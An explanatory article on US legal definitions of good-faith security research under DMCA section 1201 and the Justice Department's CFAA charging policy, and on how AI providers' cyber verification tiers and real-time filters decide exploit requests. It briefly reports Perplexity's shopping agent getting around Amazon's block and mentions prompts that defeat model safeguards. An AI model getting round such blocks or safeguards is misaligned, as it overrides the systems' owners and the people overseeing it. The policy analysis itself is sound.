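# What legal definitions of good-faith security research can teach AI usage policies

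## What is good-faith security research, and where is it defined?

Good-faith security research means testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws in software and devices, while taking care to avoid harm and using the results mainly to improve security. University researchers, security firms, manufacturers' own testers and hobbyists all do it. They use largely the same methods as criminals. They take a product apart, look for a mistake in it and show what the mistake makes possible. Lawmakers and regulators in the United States have therefore had to define the difference between the two groups, and their most detailed wording is in a copyright regulation that the Librarian of Congress reissues every three years. Companies that offer access to AI models face the same problem, because researchers and criminals can both use a model that finds mistakes in programs.

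A software maker might publish a notice about a flaw in its web server, with the affected version number, a short description and a fix. A user might then paste the notice into a conversation with an AI model and ask for a program that uses the flaw to run a command on a server with the old version. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a device that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. An administrator with two hundred servers may want this exploit to find out which of them still lack the fix. A consultant may want it for a test that a client has paid for, and a student for an old machine on her own desk. A thief may want it because he knows that many companies take weeks to install fixes. All four could type the same words, so the request is dual-use, meaning that an answer would serve a defender and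 an attacker equally.

The differences between these people lie outside the text, in who owns the server, what the owner has agreed to and what will happen to the program afterwards. A user can add a sentence about any of these, for instance that he has permission to test the system. Honest users often do, but a thief can write the same sentence just as easily. Technical fluency is no better a sign of honesty, since competent attackers and defenders write much alike.

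Several sets of rules apply to such requests, and each covers different acts. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so a researcher can break this law by bypassing the lock on the computer in her own car. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA, is the main federal law against computer intrusion. It forbids, among other things, accessing a computer without authorization, whether or not the computer has a copyright lock. A usage policy is a company's own set of rules rather than a law. A provider (a company that offers access to an AI model) sets the policy for its users and enforces it by refusing requests or closing accounts.

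Section 1201 probably wouldn't apply to the web-server exploit, because the server has no copyright lock to break. The copyright regulation is still worth reading closely for its definition of a legitimate tester. Officials have revised that definition in public several times, and the Justice Department largely adopted it in 2022 for its charging policy, the instructions to federal prosecutors on when to bring CFAA cases.

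### The definition, clause by clause

Section 201.40 of title 37 of the Code of Federal Regulations lifts the ban on breaking digital locks on computer programs when the purpose is solely good-faith security research, and it defines that phrase. The current wording dates from October 2021.

Under the definition, a researcher must access the program "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must do so in good faith. Someone may test a product without knowing whether it has a flaw, study a flaw that others have found, or repair one. Writing an exploit is not listed, but it can qualify because demonstrating that a flaw works is an ordinary part of testing. The word "solely" rules out mixed purposes, so a person who breaks the lock on a games console both to study its flaws and to play copied games loses the exemption.

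This clause is circular because it defines good-faith security research as access for good-faith testing, and "good faith" is the term that most needs defining. In practice, the definition has to rely on the remaining clauses, which are more concrete.

One condition is that the work must take place in an environment "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This applies to the test's design, not its result. A researcher who disconnected a pump from every patient and network has a good claim to have met it, even if the test went wrong in a way she could not have foreseen. A researcher who tried an attack on a moving car on a public road has not met it, even if nobody was hurt. The word "any" is broad, and the clause neither lists harms nor sets a threshold.

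Another condition is that researchers use the information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the class of devices on which the program runs, or of the people who use those devices. They must also not use or keep it in a way that makes copyright infringement easier. Because the word is "primarily" rather than "solely", researchers may also publish for academic credit, collect rewards from manufacturers and build reputations on their findings, so long as security remains the main use. The condition covers the whole class of devices, so a flaw found in one thermostat may lead to work that protects every thermostat of that type. Unlike the other conditions, this one depends on what happens after the test, so nobody can know when a researcher breaks the lock whether she will satisfy it.

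Besides meeting the definition, a researcher must satisfy a condition on access in one of two ways. She can work on a "lawfully acquired device or machine" on which the program runs, such as a router she bought in a shop. Or she can work on a computer, system or network with authorization, meaning permission from its owner or operator. The regulation once also restricted the types of device, and manufacturers and researchers argued over that limit for years. The condition now depends on the researcher's rights over a particular machine, which can't be determined from the program itself.

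A researcher who meets all these conditions is protected under only one law. The regulation expressly provides no safe harbor (a promise or rule that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to punishment or a lawsuit) under other laws, including the CFAA. It also protects only the person who breaks the lock. Section 1201 separately forbids trafficking in tools for breaking locks, and Congress gave the Librarian no authority to make exceptions to that ban, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round of rulemaking. When an AI model writes a lock-breaking program for a researcher, the model's provider is more like a supplier of the tool than its user, and the researcher's exemption does not cover suppliers. A general-purpose model probably does not fall under the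 trafficking ban, which covers tools that people design or market mainly for breaking locks, but the provider still cannot rely on the exemption.

### How the triennial rulemaking works

The definition's odd form comes partly from the procedure that produced it. Section 1201 contains some permanent exceptions and a process for creating temporary ones, called the triennial rulemaking. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), Congress intended this process as a "fail-safe" to keep the ban from blocking lawful uses of copyrighted works. The Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress and headed by the Register of Copyrights, runs the rulemaking.

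The rulemaking begins with petitions, in which anyone may propose a new exemption. At this stage, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's petition form, a "short, plain statement" of what the petitioner wants to do is enough. The Office sorts the proposals into classes, publishes them, and takes three rounds of written comments. Supporters present their whole case in the first round, including legal argument and evidence, opponents respond in the second, and supporters reply in the third without adding new evidence. The Office then holds hearings on whatever the written record has left unclear, and the Register consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Register sends the Librarian a written recommendation with proposed regulatory text, and the Librarian adopts the final rule.

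Supporters must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that over the next three years the ban will hinder people in using a particular class of works in ways that do not infringe copyright. The Register weighs five statutory factors: the availability of copyrighted works; their availability for archives, preservation and education; the effect of the ban on activities such as criticism, teaching and research; the effect of lock-breaking on the market for the works; and anything else the Librarian considers appropriate. Physical danger, fraud and intrusion are not among the named factors, and the Register wrote in 2024, about medical devices, that the Office generally leaves other regulatory schemes out of its analysis because its concern is copyright. The best-known American definition of responsible hacking therefore came out of a proceeding mainly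 about copyright, which is a reason for some caution in applying it to AI models, where copyright is seldom the worry.

The statute also requires the Librarian to exempt "a particular class of works", which seems to mean a category of objects such as films, games or engine software. A definition based on a person's purposes does not obviously fit. But in 2006 the Register took the position, cited in the 2024 rule, that the Office may narrow a class "by reference to the use or user". This allows the Librarian to exempt the software in voting machines only for people who test it in good faith, instead of having to exempt it for everyone or no one.

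Every exemption expires after three years. Until 2018, supporters had to prove their case again each time. Since then, the Office has used a streamlined procedure for renewals that nobody seriously contests. A petitioner fills in a form, explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption, and signs a declaration from personal knowledge that, as far as she knows, the facts and the law have not materially changed. The declaration is an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, with consequences if it is false. The Office accepts it as evidence only after giving others a chance to contradict it. To stop a renewal, an opponent must offer what the Office calls "meaningful opposition", which means new legal or factual developments that undermine the old record. Speculation, unsupported opinion, and complaints that some users may be going beyond what the exemption allows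 do not count.

The procedure can be very simple. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg describes filing a request on his own in August 2026 to renew an exemption for people who use third-party materials in 3D printers. No one opposed the request, and in October the Office announced that it intended to renew the exemption.

### The security exemptions since 1998

The definition developed in stages, and most of its phrases are older than the term itself. The table gives the date each exemption took effect, except in the first two rows, which give the date of enactment.

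| Date | What the exemption covers | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 1998 | Section 1201(g): encryption research on lawfully obtained copies | Permanent; the researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission |
| October 28, 1998 | Section 1201(j): security testing of a computer, system or network | Permanent; the tester needs the owner's or operator's authorization |
| November 27, 2006 | Music CDs whose copy protection creates or exploits security flaws | First temporary exemption for security work |
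| July 27, 2010 | Video games on personal computers | Games replace CDs; the "primarily" clause on use of findings appears |
| October 28, 2012 | None | The 2010 exemption lapses |
| October 28, 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, implantable medical devices | First definition of "good-faith security research"; a 12-month delay for all but voting machines |
| October 28, 2018 | Programs on any lawfully acquired device, or on any system with authorization | The list of device types goes; a "controlled" environment becomes simply an environment |
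| October 28, 2021 | Same | Breaking another law no longer forfeits the exemption |
| October 28, 2024 | Same | Renewal without change |

Congress had already supplied the core phrase in Section 1201(j), which describes good-faith testing, investigating or correcting of "a security flaw or vulnerability". The exception is narrow and applies only to someone who accesses a computer with its owner's permission. The factors in the tester's favor include using the results solely for that owner's security or sharing them directly with the developer. Section 1201(g), on encryption, includes factors about the researcher herself, such as whether she has appropriate training or experience and whether she tells the copyright owner what she found. The later regulation has no test of credentials, so it applies equally to amateurs and professors.

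The limits of the permanent exceptions became clear in 2005, when the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software on customers' computers and left those computers open to attack. Edward Felten and Alex Halderman, computer scientists at Princeton University, had found vulnerabilities in the software but held back for several weeks while they consulted lawyers about Section 1201. It was unclear whether the exception for testing computers applied, because the software protected music rather than a computer. The 2006 exemption resolved the question only for CDs of that kind. The 2010 exemption was also narrow. Supporters had sought one for a wider range of works, but the Librarian limited it to copy protection on computer games because their evidence concerned games.

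Both exemptions followed a scandal, and each covered only the product that had caused it. The 2015 rule was the first to describe the researcher's conduct in general terms, though it also kept a list of devices. The 2018 rule dropped the list, so only conduct and access separated permitted testing from forbidden lock-breaking. The 2021 change mattered a good deal because, before it, a researcher who broke some unrelated law in the course of her work, or was merely unsure whether she had, could lose her protection under copyright law too. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021), which contains the Register's recommendation, treats security research as a separate class and discusses it for about 25 pages. The 2024 renewal took one paragraph. According to the 2024 final rule, several organizations and researchers petitioned for it, citing professors' work on voting machines,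 smartphones and equipment behind the financial system, and nobody objected.

### The tenth rulemaking

The current round of rulemaking opened in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists 27 exemptions open to renewal, including "Computer programs for purposes of good-faith security research." The Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28, 2026, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Librarian has yet to adopt the final rule, but the 2021 wording for security research will in all likelihood apply from October 2027 to October 2030.

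New evidence kept the medical exemption from being renewed like the others. In 2023 three organizations opposed this exemption, arguing that it undercut federal standards for maintaining medical equipment and that a recent Supreme Court decision on fair use had changed the law. The Register found in 2024 that neither point changed the earlier analysis. In 2026 the trade association AdvaMed returned with sworn declarations from device executives. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter article for investors, reports its argument that servicing software and clinical software are separate works behind separate locks, and that manufacturers sell access to the servicing material on its own. The Office concluded that this evidence might make the old record unreliable. It has not refused the exemption, but supporters must now prove their case from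 the beginning. Gayed also notes that the Office set aside one of the eight petitions in favor because it was only two brief sentences long.

The medical exemption is now part of ten proposed classes that go through the full process. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opposition on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22, 2027. The six classes that Gayed names concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None is about security research or the testing of AI models. The television class comes closest because it would let owners remove software that recognizes what they are watching, though removing an unwanted function differs from looking for a flaw.

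Elsewhere in the notice, the Office responds to publishers who had raised the use of AI training data. It says academic researchers may break digital locks to compile such data under the existing exemption for text and data mining, within that exemption's limits. This response concerns building models, not testing them. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office had turned down an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems in the previous rulemaking round.

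### Judging afterwards and deciding beforehand

Under Section 1201, a researcher needs no license and files no notice before she starts work. She reads the conditions, decides for herself that she meets them and breaks the digital lock. If a manufacturer thinks she was wrong, it can sue, and only then does anyone else examine the facts. The evidence can include a receipt for the device, a contract with the system's owner, laboratory notes, messages to colleagues, and the paper she published or the sale of her exploit. Witnesses testify and opposing lawyers question them. The word "solely" is workable here because a judge can infer her purpose from this evidence, and "primarily" is workable because the use has already happened.

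The prospect of a court case helps deter people from falsely claiming to do good-faith research. Under the copyright statute, someone who breaks a digital lock on that pretext risks damages of up to $2,500 for each act, and possibly a criminal charge if they did it for profit. The law can let people decide for themselves whether their work qualifies because courts can review that decision later.

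A provider has to judge the same person earlier, when the request for the web-server exploit arrives and there has been no test, no harm and no use of any findings. The provider has the words of the request, the rest of the conversation and whatever it knows about the account, and the model answers or declines within seconds. By comparison, the Copyright Office's last rulemaking took nearly seventeen months, from the opening notice in June 2023 to the final rule, and it decided only on general conditions, not on any individual. Some of the facts that the legal definition depends on already exist when the request arrives, such as who owns the server and whether the owner has agreed to a test, and a provider might in principle find them out. Others, such as whether the user will apply the exploit mainly to improve security, do not exist yet, so the provider can only predict them or rely on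 the user's promise.

A court can wait for better evidence more safely than a provider can. A judge who hears a case a year late can still award damages for unlawful conduct. If a provider learns even an hour late that it helped a thief, it can close his account, but he keeps the exploit. Refusing everyone also does harm, because the administrator's servers stay unchecked while the thief looks for the same program elsewhere. A judge can also find for the student and against the thief, but a provider that knows only their identical words must give both the same answer, unless it can learn something about them that they did not type.

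## What does the US Justice Department's 2022 policy protect?

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people doing good-faith security research. It took its definition from the copyright rulemaking and changed a few words. The stakes were higher than in copyright because a researcher who misjudges the CFAA risks prison even if she makes no money from her work. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, but companies have since copied the definition into their promises to researchers.

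### Two ways to break the law

Most CFAA offenses involve access to a "protected computer". The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015) defines this to include any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which in practice means anything connected to the internet. The offense that matters most to researchers is intentionally accessing such a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information from it. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Prosecutors need not show an intent to steal or do damage, so a researcher who runs an exploit against a stranger's web server and reads one file as proof has probably committed this offense.

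An outsider who breaks into a computer accesses it "without authorization", a phrase Congress left undefined. An insider exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years the Justice Department read this to cover people who used their access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, breaking an employer's computer rules or a website's terms of service could be a crime.

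The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States*, decided 6–3 on June 3, 2021. A police officer had taken money to search a license-plate database with his valid login, which his department's rules did not allow. The Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, someone with valid access commits the offense only by taking information from a part of the computer that is closed to him, such as a folder or database. The National Association for Public Defense quotes the Court's illustration, in which someone with access to "Folder Y" may take information from it even for a bad reason, but breaks the law by taking information from "Folder X", which he has no right to open. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in a passage that the Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme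 Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* reproduces.

The law professor Orin Kerr had urged the Court to count only technical barriers, such as passwords, as gates. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* explains that Barrett left the question open, so a written rule might still count as one. The decision also did little for anyone without an account. It helps a researcher who studies the pages her own login displays, even if the site's terms ban testing, but not one who uses a flaw to enter a server that was never open to her.

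### What prosecutors must consider

The charging policy covers both offenses and replaced a 2014 policy. It is the section titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* in the Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors. Prosecutors may charge access without authorization only if no one entitled to authorize the access had done so, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized, and prosecution would serve the Department's goals of promoting privacy and cybersecurity.

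Prosecutors weigh eight factors to judge whether a case serves those goals. Seven are matters of degree or circumstance, such as how sensitive the computer was, how much harm the victim suffered and whether a conviction would deter others. The eighth is much closer to an order, since a prosecutor "should decline prosecution if available evidence shows" that the defendant's conduct consisted of good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to. This doesn't protect a thief who happens to hurt nobody, because he lacks the intent, or a well-meaning tester who is reckless with a hospital's network, because of how he conducts the test. Nor does it protect someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the system's owner, even if he calls it research.

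Prosecutors cannot make this judgment without consulting the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, a group of specialists in the Department's Criminal Division. If the specialists advise against charges in writing, an office that still wants to bring them must first inform the Deputy Attorney General. If the charge is exceeding authorized access, the office needs the Deputy Attorney General's approval.

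### The borrowed definition

The Department tells prosecutors to apply the definition that the Register of Copyrights recommended in 2021, but the policy's wording differs from the copyright regulation's. The table compares the two, using the regulation's text as reproduced by Rapid7 (2018), a security company. The last row covers a condition that the regulation places outside the definition.

| Element | Copyright exemption | Charging policy |
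|---|---|---|
| What the researcher accesses | "a computer program" | "a computer" |
| Purpose | "solely" good-faith testing, investigation or correction | Same |
| Avoiding harm | "an environment designed to avoid any harm" | "a manner designed to avoid any harm" |
| Whose security the findings must primarily serve | The class of devices or machines on which the program runs, or their users | The class of devices, machines "or online services" to which the computer belongs, or their users |
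| Copyright infringement | Researchers must not use or keep findings in a way that makes it easier | No condition |
| Right of access | A lawfully acquired device, or the owner's or operator's authorization | No condition |

An environment is a place or a set-up, such as a laboratory bench with a medical pump on it. Someone testing an online service can't arrange the environment, because the service runs on its owner's machines among other people's data. She can still choose her manner of working by sending few requests, using only accounts she created and stopping as soon as she has proof. If the Department had kept the word "environment", it might have excluded most research on live services, despite adding "online services" elsewhere in the definition.

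The change of word also affects what an AI provider could see. When a model only writes an exploit, the provider can't see the environment or manner of the test. The provider can see much of the manner if the model runs the test itself, command by command, but often can't tell whether the target is a practice server or a company's payroll system.

The policy does not require the owner's permission, and this omission makes a larger difference. A researcher who has permission is not accessing the computer without authorization, so she has little need of the policy. One who probes a stranger's server unasked can hope that prosecutors will decline the case if she was careful and used her findings well. A usage policy that requires the owner's permission is stricter than the Justice Department on this point. The stricter rule may still suit a provider better, because someone can in principle check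 for permission before the test begins, when there is no conduct yet to judge.

### Terms of service and usage policies

The Department has largely ruled out prosecuting people for breaking a contract. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for violating the terms of a web service open to the public, or argue that the violation automatically canceled the person's permission to use the service. Someone who invents details for a dating profile, or uses a pseudonym on a site that bans them, may have broken a contract but should not face federal charges. A charge of exceeding authorized access also requires that the computer be divided into areas "through computer code or configuration, rather than through contracts".

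Written rules can still matter when a contract bars a person from particular files or accounts in all circumstances, not just for certain uses. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) suggests that charges on this basis may conflict with *Van Buren*, since a written ban on files that someone can open in practice is arguably a limit on use. Written rules can also matter when the owner withdraws permission in a clear message, such as a cease-and-desist letter. Once the person has received and understood it, the Department treats further access as unauthorized. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that companies such as Facebook and LinkedIn had sent such letters to researchers and journalists whose access they disliked, and that the policy let these companies turn opponents into potential criminals.

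A usage policy is also a contract, and many of its rules on security work limit the purposes for which people may use the model. A provider may allow a user to request an exploit for a test but not for a theft. Under *Van Buren*, breaking such a rule does not amount to exceeding authorized access. Suppose a user falsely claims to have permission, gets an exploit from a model and attacks a server with it. He can be charged with breaking into the server, and he has broken his contract with the provider. But he probably hasn't committed an access offense against the provider, because he had the same access to the model as every other customer.

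Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards are harder to classify. Leonard Bailey, who headed the Department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop the policy, discussed them in an August 2026 talk. According to *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers*, a post by the disclosure project disclose.io, he considered it unsettled whether such a prompt counts as unauthorized access when the computer is meant to take commands.

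Closing an account may have more legal effect than publishing a list of forbidden uses. If a provider plainly tells a user that he may no longer use its service, and he returns under another name, his case looks much like that of someone who ignored a cease-and-desist letter. For most other breaches, the provider has to rely on its own remedies, such as refusing requests, suspending accounts or suing for breach of contract.

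### Limits of the protection

The Department wrote the policy "solely for the guidance of attorneys for the government", and nobody can enforce it in court. If federal prosecutors charged a researcher despite the policy, she could not have the case dismissed on that ground. She could still argue that she had not broken the statute, but the statute does not list good-faith research as a defense. State prosecutors can ignore the policy, and many states have their own hacking laws.

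The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers. The CFAA lets a person or company that suffers damage or loss sue the person responsible, for instance when the losses reach $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage, so a company might reach the threshold by paying consultants to look for damage, even if they find none.

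Private lawsuits may have worried researchers more than prosecution did. SC Media's *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and 'good faith' security research* reported in 2022 that the Department had reviewed a decade of its cases and found only one against a security researcher for doing research. Bailey said he had come to see that researchers had a legitimate complaint, but mainly about private parties.

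The policy also leaves the definition's vaguest words unexplained. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Jenner & Block asked whether viewing someone's confidential data counts as harm, and what standard prosecutors would use to decide whether a use was "primarily" for security. The EFF argued that "solely" might exclude researchers who also get paid or speak at conferences. That reading seems too strict, since the definition allows secondary uses of the findings. Morrison Foerster, in *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, expected the policy to cover work under a bug bounty program, in which a company pays for reports of flaws. But bounty hunters usually have the company's permission already, so it remains doubtful whether the policy protects a researcher who tests uninvited and hopes for a reward.

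### The policy in 2026

The EFF also warned that a future administration could withdraw the policy at any time, but none had by late 2026. In May 2026, the manual's text still matched the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* as issued in May 2022, apart from small details such as a missing cross-reference to a section on national security. In October 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the policy as the Department's current position while discussing whether AI companies could face charges when their agents break into other organizations' systems. The original press release has moved to an archive site, but the instructions to prosecutors remain in force.

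No court is known to have decided a case based on the policy. The lack of rulings is weak evidence of how well the policy works, because a case that prosecutors decline produces no judgment, and defendants who are prosecuted can't rely on the policy.

The trial of Paige Thompson, a former Amazon worker who took data from the bank Capital One, suggests what evidence can separate a researcher from a thief. Prosecutors argued that she never planned to tell the bank about its weak security, bragged to friends online and used its servers to mine cryptocurrency, according to Law Street Media's *Jury Finds Ex-Amazon Worker Guilty of Computer Access Crimes*. In June 2022, weeks after the policy took effect, a jury convicted her of wire fraud and several CFAA offenses. This evidence concerned what she said, did and failed to do around the break-in, and none of it would have appeared in a request for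 help with the technique.

Private lawsuits are still governed by the statute alone. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled on Amazon's CFAA claim against the AI company Perplexity, whose software agent shops for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, and Perplexity got around the block. According to an article in Techdirt's *cfaa* archive, the court rejected a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the agent is only a tool and that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. By the same reasoning, a user who sends an AI agent to test a server may be legally responsible for the access.

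### A common text for companies

Some critics thought the policy changed very little. Jenner & Block found it unclear how much the Justice Department's approach would change, and the Department's announcement did not suggest a major shift. It quoted Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco as saying that the Department had never had any interest in bringing criminal cases over such research. If the Department's count of one case in a decade is right, the policy can't have prevented many prosecutions.

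The policy gave organizations a definition of good-faith security research that they could share. In 2022, Bailey asked the security community to work out what good research looks like in practice, since he thought researchers were better placed to do so than the government. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, a framework on disclose.io, begins from the Department's definition. HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting flaws to organizations, repeats the definition word for word in explaining its Gold Standard Safe Harbor. HackerOne compares standard terms of this kind to the Creative Commons licenses for creative works, since researchers don't have to interpret a new text for every organization.

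An organization that adopts the Gold Standard safe harbor declares good-faith research to be authorized and promises not to take legal action over it. Because the promise comes from the party most likely to sue, it covers the risk of a lawsuit, which the Justice Department could not remove. HackerOne turns on this safe harbor by default for new programs and offers a separate one for AI research. HackerOne also says an organization should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree, and look to established practice if they can't.

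IBM (2025) also used the definition, but dropped "correction", perhaps because it did not want outsiders repairing its systems. It also added IBM to the "individuals" and "the public" whom researchers must avoid harming. Under the Department's wording, it is unclear whether a company's lost revenue counts as harm. IBM's wording settles that in the company's favor, but may create a problem for a researcher whose findings help the public and embarrass IBM. In return, IBM waives any of its terms and conditions that conflict with its standard for good-faith research.

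IBM also added rules that are easier to apply than the definition. Researchers may use an exploit only as far as necessary to confirm that a flaw exists. They may not copy data out, keep lasting access, move on to other systems or run tests that overload a service. These rules make "designed to avoid any harm" much more concrete, and IBM can often use its own server logs to check whether researchers followed them. An AI provider could copy all of these rules into a usage policy, but when a user attacks someone else's server with an exploit that a model wrote, the logs belong to the server's owner, not the provider.

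The Justice Department can subpoena such logs and has specialists to interpret them. It also has to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the defendant knew the facts that made her access unauthorized, so doubt about a researcher generally works in her favor. A provider that makes the same definition a condition of getting help may unintentionally shift the burden of proof to the user, who gets no exploit unless she can demonstrate good faith. No prosecutor would think of charging an administrator for checking her own servers, but a provider could refuse to help her because she can't show that the servers are hers.

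## What do AI providers ask of users who do security work?

By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran a program that gives approved users more help with security work than other customers get. All three approve users mainly by checking who they are, because a user's intent is seldom clear from the request. OpenAI gave this reason when it opened its program in February, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), using the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could lead to a repair or an attack. An administrator who wants to check her two hundred servers can therefore get past a refusal by proving that she is a real person with a security job and stating, without proof, that the servers are hers.

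### Rules for every customer

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses the company's products. It forbids compromising computer systems without authorization, which includes looking for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, writing malware and flooding a service until it stops (a denial-of-service attack). The policy makes an exception for security research on systems that the user owns, operates or has the owner's permission to test. The exception also covers work within the scope of a bug bounty program or a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is an organization's standing invitation to report flaws.

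Anthropic's exception applies only if the activity "complies with applicable law". The copyright exemption has had no such condition since 2021. A researcher who breaks a minor law during an authorized test therefore keeps her copyright exemption but falls outside Anthropic's exception, although Anthropic would rarely find out. The exception also excludes the careful researcher who tests someone else's system without permission, who stands to gain most from the Justice Department's charging policy.

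OpenAI says less about security work in its general rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" and give abusive hacking as an example. The word "another's" makes ownership the test, and the ban does not mention the owner's consent. Read literally, it covers a consultant who breaks into a client's server at the client's request, though OpenAI can't mean that, since it runs a program for such work. Still, a consultant has to read the program's rules to learn that permission matters. The policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing", which mainly concerns people who test the models themselves.

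Automated filters enforce these rules while the user is typing. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* divided what the filters block into two groups. Users could apply for verification to lift blocks on "high risk dual use" work, which included writing exploits and attack tools. They could not do so for ransomware and mass data theft, because these have almost no defensive use. Anthropic also states in its policy that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

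### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a program that people can apply to if the filters interrupt their work. The program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. All three levels include the same models but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
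| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests (simulated attacks), exploit development, attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
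| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Business check, plus proof of professional standing | Business check, proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

To get Defense Access, an individual shows a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to basic account security. Neither has to name a target or show a contract.

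Red Team Access requires much more, and nearly all of it concerns the applicant's competence and reputation. A company's own red team (employees who attack its systems to test the defenses) must show that the company has a security program, such as through a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must also name its leader and submit professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. An established testing firm can qualify with one item, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show recent client work.

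In-house and government teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The list of evidence for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, which is odd because their targets nearly always belong to someone else. The Usage Policy still binds these firms, and the program's terms may require the same confirmation. But the published application requires it mainly when the tester and the system's owner work for the same employer.

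Approval initially covers only internal use, meaning work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research as internal, even though the targets are other companies' systems. Work for customers is external use and needs separate approval for each service. One example is a managed service, in which a firm's staff use the model and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic has also begun to approve defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write prompts.

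These rules treat the people who might ask for the web-server exploit differently. Defense Access probably covers the administrator, since running an exploit is a common way to confirm a vulnerability. It might also cover the student, if she has a paid plan and a passport. The consultant, who wants to attack a client's system, needs a firm with Red Team Access and then approval for external use. The thief can apply for Defense Access too, but he would have to lie about his work and either give his real name or use someone else's identity.

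Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and "any request with stated malicious intent". The last ban applies only to people who state their intent. A request for a tool to flood a website is easier to recognize, whoever sends it. Requests that could cause physical damage are harder to recognize, because the same command might open a valve on a test bench or at a waterworks. These bans apparently apply even when the owner consents, whereas the Usage Policy's exception seems to let people run a flooding test against their own server.

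Anthropic requires participants to accept data retention so it can look for misuse. Organizations with an existing exemption can use the program internally without retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage that they control. The requirement has already shut out most customers on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that does not yet support human review of safety flags. If a victim reports an attack, Anthropic may be able to use the retained data to compare it with what a verified user requested months earlier, which would give the company some of the hindsight a court has.

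### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, as a pilot based on identity checks. On April 14, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work, for the most thoroughly vetted of them. The successor program, Daybreak, launched in May and gained two tiers on August 10, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

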